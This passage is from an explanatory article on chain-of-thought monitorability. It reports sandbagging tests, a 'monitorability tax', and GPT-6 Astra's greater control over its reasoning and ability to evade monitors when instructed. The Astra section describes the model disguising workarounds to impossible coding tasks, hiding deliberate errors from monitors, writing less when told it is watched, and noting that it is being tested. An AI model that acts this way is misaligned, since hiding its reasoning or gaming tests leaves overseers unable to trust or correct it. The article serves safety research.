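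One test, which measured whether a monitor could detect sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), did seem to show a late decline. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later traced the decline to a statistical error. They had kept every problem on which the intervention seemed to increase sandbagging. Even if the intervention does nothing, about half the problems will seem to show an increase by chance, and the monitor is then marked down for not detecting sandbagging when the errors were honest.

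The corrected method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. From about step 600 onward, fewer than 10% of the problems passed this check, too few to report a result. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the test no longer showed whether a monitor would catch it. This difficulty will recur, because measuring how visible misbehavior is requires examples of it, and a model that has replaced its hacks with honest work produces very few.

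### A smaller model that reasons for longer

Longer reasoning is easier to monitor, so a developer can improve monitorability by choosing a smaller model that reasons for longer, without changing the training. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks, and compared their monitorability at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more reasoning that never appears in the text.

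The invented figures below show what the developer pays.

| Option | Computing per token | Tokens written | Total computing | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 70% | 0.50 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 70% | 0.75 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 73% | 0.60 |

For a developer who would otherwise run the large model briefly, accuracy stays at 70% but each answer takes 2.5 times as much computing, a tax of 150% by Leike's measure. For a developer who would have used 10,000 units of computing anyway, the tax is lost accuracy, since the large model would have reached 73% with the same amount. OpenAI calls both a "monitorability tax" and found that the loss of capability in the second comparison was small. Neither comparison includes the longer wait for an answer.

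Both drawbacks come from using the model, not from giving up gains in training. Using the small model instead of the large one can also change the solution, because the overseer gets the small model's answers rather than the large model's answers with a better explanation.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one noticeably did not fit the pattern of the others. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects as the training. On less familiar tasks, a small model's performance might drop by more than extra reasoning could make up.

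### Early gains in open models

The early rise in OpenAI's runs suggested that ordinary training by itself might make reasoning more monitorable. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested this on two small open models, with 4 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They rewarded only correct answers and the right format, and tracked g-mean² over 800 training steps. The table gives average changes across the two models on a selection of science, coding and general questions.

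| Training tasks | Gain by the best point in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types mixed | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability improved mostly early in training, as OpenAI had found, but the gains depended heavily on the tasks. Training the larger model on science made it slightly less monitorable on science questions and considerably less monitorable on code. The early figures also somewhat overstate the gains, because each comes from the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps.

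Monitorability and capability rose together on some subjects and moved in opposite directions on others. A final stage of training on instruction-following tasks raised the peak score from 0.542 to 0.639 in the larger model and from 0.420 to 0.566 in the smaller one, although the versions given this stage also had more training in total.

Xiong and colleagues link the gains to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. They found little sign that the answers depended more on the written reasoning. Most of their tests check whether the reasoning reveals the influence of a hint in the prompt. A model that pays closer attention to the prompt may mention the hint more often without changing how it reaches its answer. That would help a monitor looking for hints but might not help one looking for a motive that nothing in the prompt suggests.

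### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a substantial drop in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The reassuring results of OpenAI's two earlier runs did not predict this drop. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning, and monitors that read everything also generally did worse. Monitors that read only actions and outputs did better.

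Most of the drop came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and more often wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely closed in three environments.

It stayed open in two others. One of them adds a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave a seemingly independent justification, like the post-hoc reasoning described at the start. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. The final answers had become more informative to an overseer, while the reasoning had become less informative.

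When given impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe workarounds as normal restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly called them ways around the rules. OpenAI considers Astra's wording more ambiguous, but not necessarily deliberate.

Some of the better scores for monitoring actions mean less than they seem to. In one test, both models carried out the same prohibited task, and Astra scored better because it hid the evidence less skillfully. In two other tests, most of the difference came from monitors misjudging Sol.

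### Control over the reasoning text

A model could also shape its reasoning to mislead a monitor. Researchers estimate this ability, called controllability, by instructing a model to write its chain of thought in a certain way, such as only in lowercase letters, and counting how often it complies while solving a problem. Lower compliance rates are better for monitoring.

Early results were encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Scores for controlling the chain of thought as instructed ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control weakened with longer reasoning and further training. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement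 learning.

Astra reversed that trend, as its control increased during training. The table combines OpenAI's results with those the UK government's AI Security Institute contributed to the system card.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, OpenAI's test | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, the institute's test | 48% | 93% |
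| Mathematics time horizon without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The first row covers only chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because short ones are easier to control. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7% at that length. Astra isn't necessarily the extreme case, since Cheng noted in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher than all current models. Nobody knew its score when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

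OpenAI also tested evasion directly, because following a style rule is different from deceiving a monitor. When it told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions and avoid detection, a monitor that read the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught 100% of the attacks at first, but merely mentioning to Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write less and lowered that share. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

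These tests measure what Astra can do when told to misbehave, and they give little indication of how often it would misbehave unprompted. But a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of good behavior from Astra than from Sol, because Astra can sometimes fake one, which Sol could seldom do.

### Solving problems without writing

The last row of the table gives the time horizon for problems that a model solves without written reasoning. The time horizon is how long people take to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's is more than eight times Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute warns that the figure may be inflated if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. The institute didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

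Harder problems still require written reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming job. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always noticed the secret work. OpenAI concludes that when Astra needs written reasoning, it can't hide that reasoning inside unrelated text.

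A longer horizon leaves fewer tasks with that protection. It also changes the monitorability tax, because letting a model reason for longer may no longer give a developer more readable evidence. If the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, the extra text may contain nothing useful to a monitor.

### What the comparison with earlier models can't show

OpenAI doesn't know why Astra changed. It is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the reasoning was involved, and it found that Astra's control over its reasoning rose along with its ability to work without it. Architecture is another possible cause. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the written sequence. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain the increase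 in control, but that statement doesn't cover the ability to solve problems silently, which recurrent depth would affect more directly.

Astra and Sol differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't separate these causes. That would require training copies of the same starting model several times with a single change and several times without it. Google's pair of runs comes closest, but it was small. Xiong and colleagues' results also suggest caution about extrapolating from small runs, since changing only the training tasks turned a gain in monitorability into a loss.

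The same difficulty affects claims about behavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. The drop could reflect less misbehavior or more concealment. Astra also did better on tests of whether it respects security restrictions, which supports the first explanation. But Apollo, an outside evaluator, found that Astra wrote about being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior in these tests were not substantial evidence either way.

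OpenAI based its decision to release Astra mainly on the model's behavior, and extended monitoring of reasoning and actions to all external use of the model with tools. It is also looking into monitors that read internal activations and into training that encourages monitorability without rewarding concealment. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behavior carries over to untested situations. It did not specify the limit in the system card.
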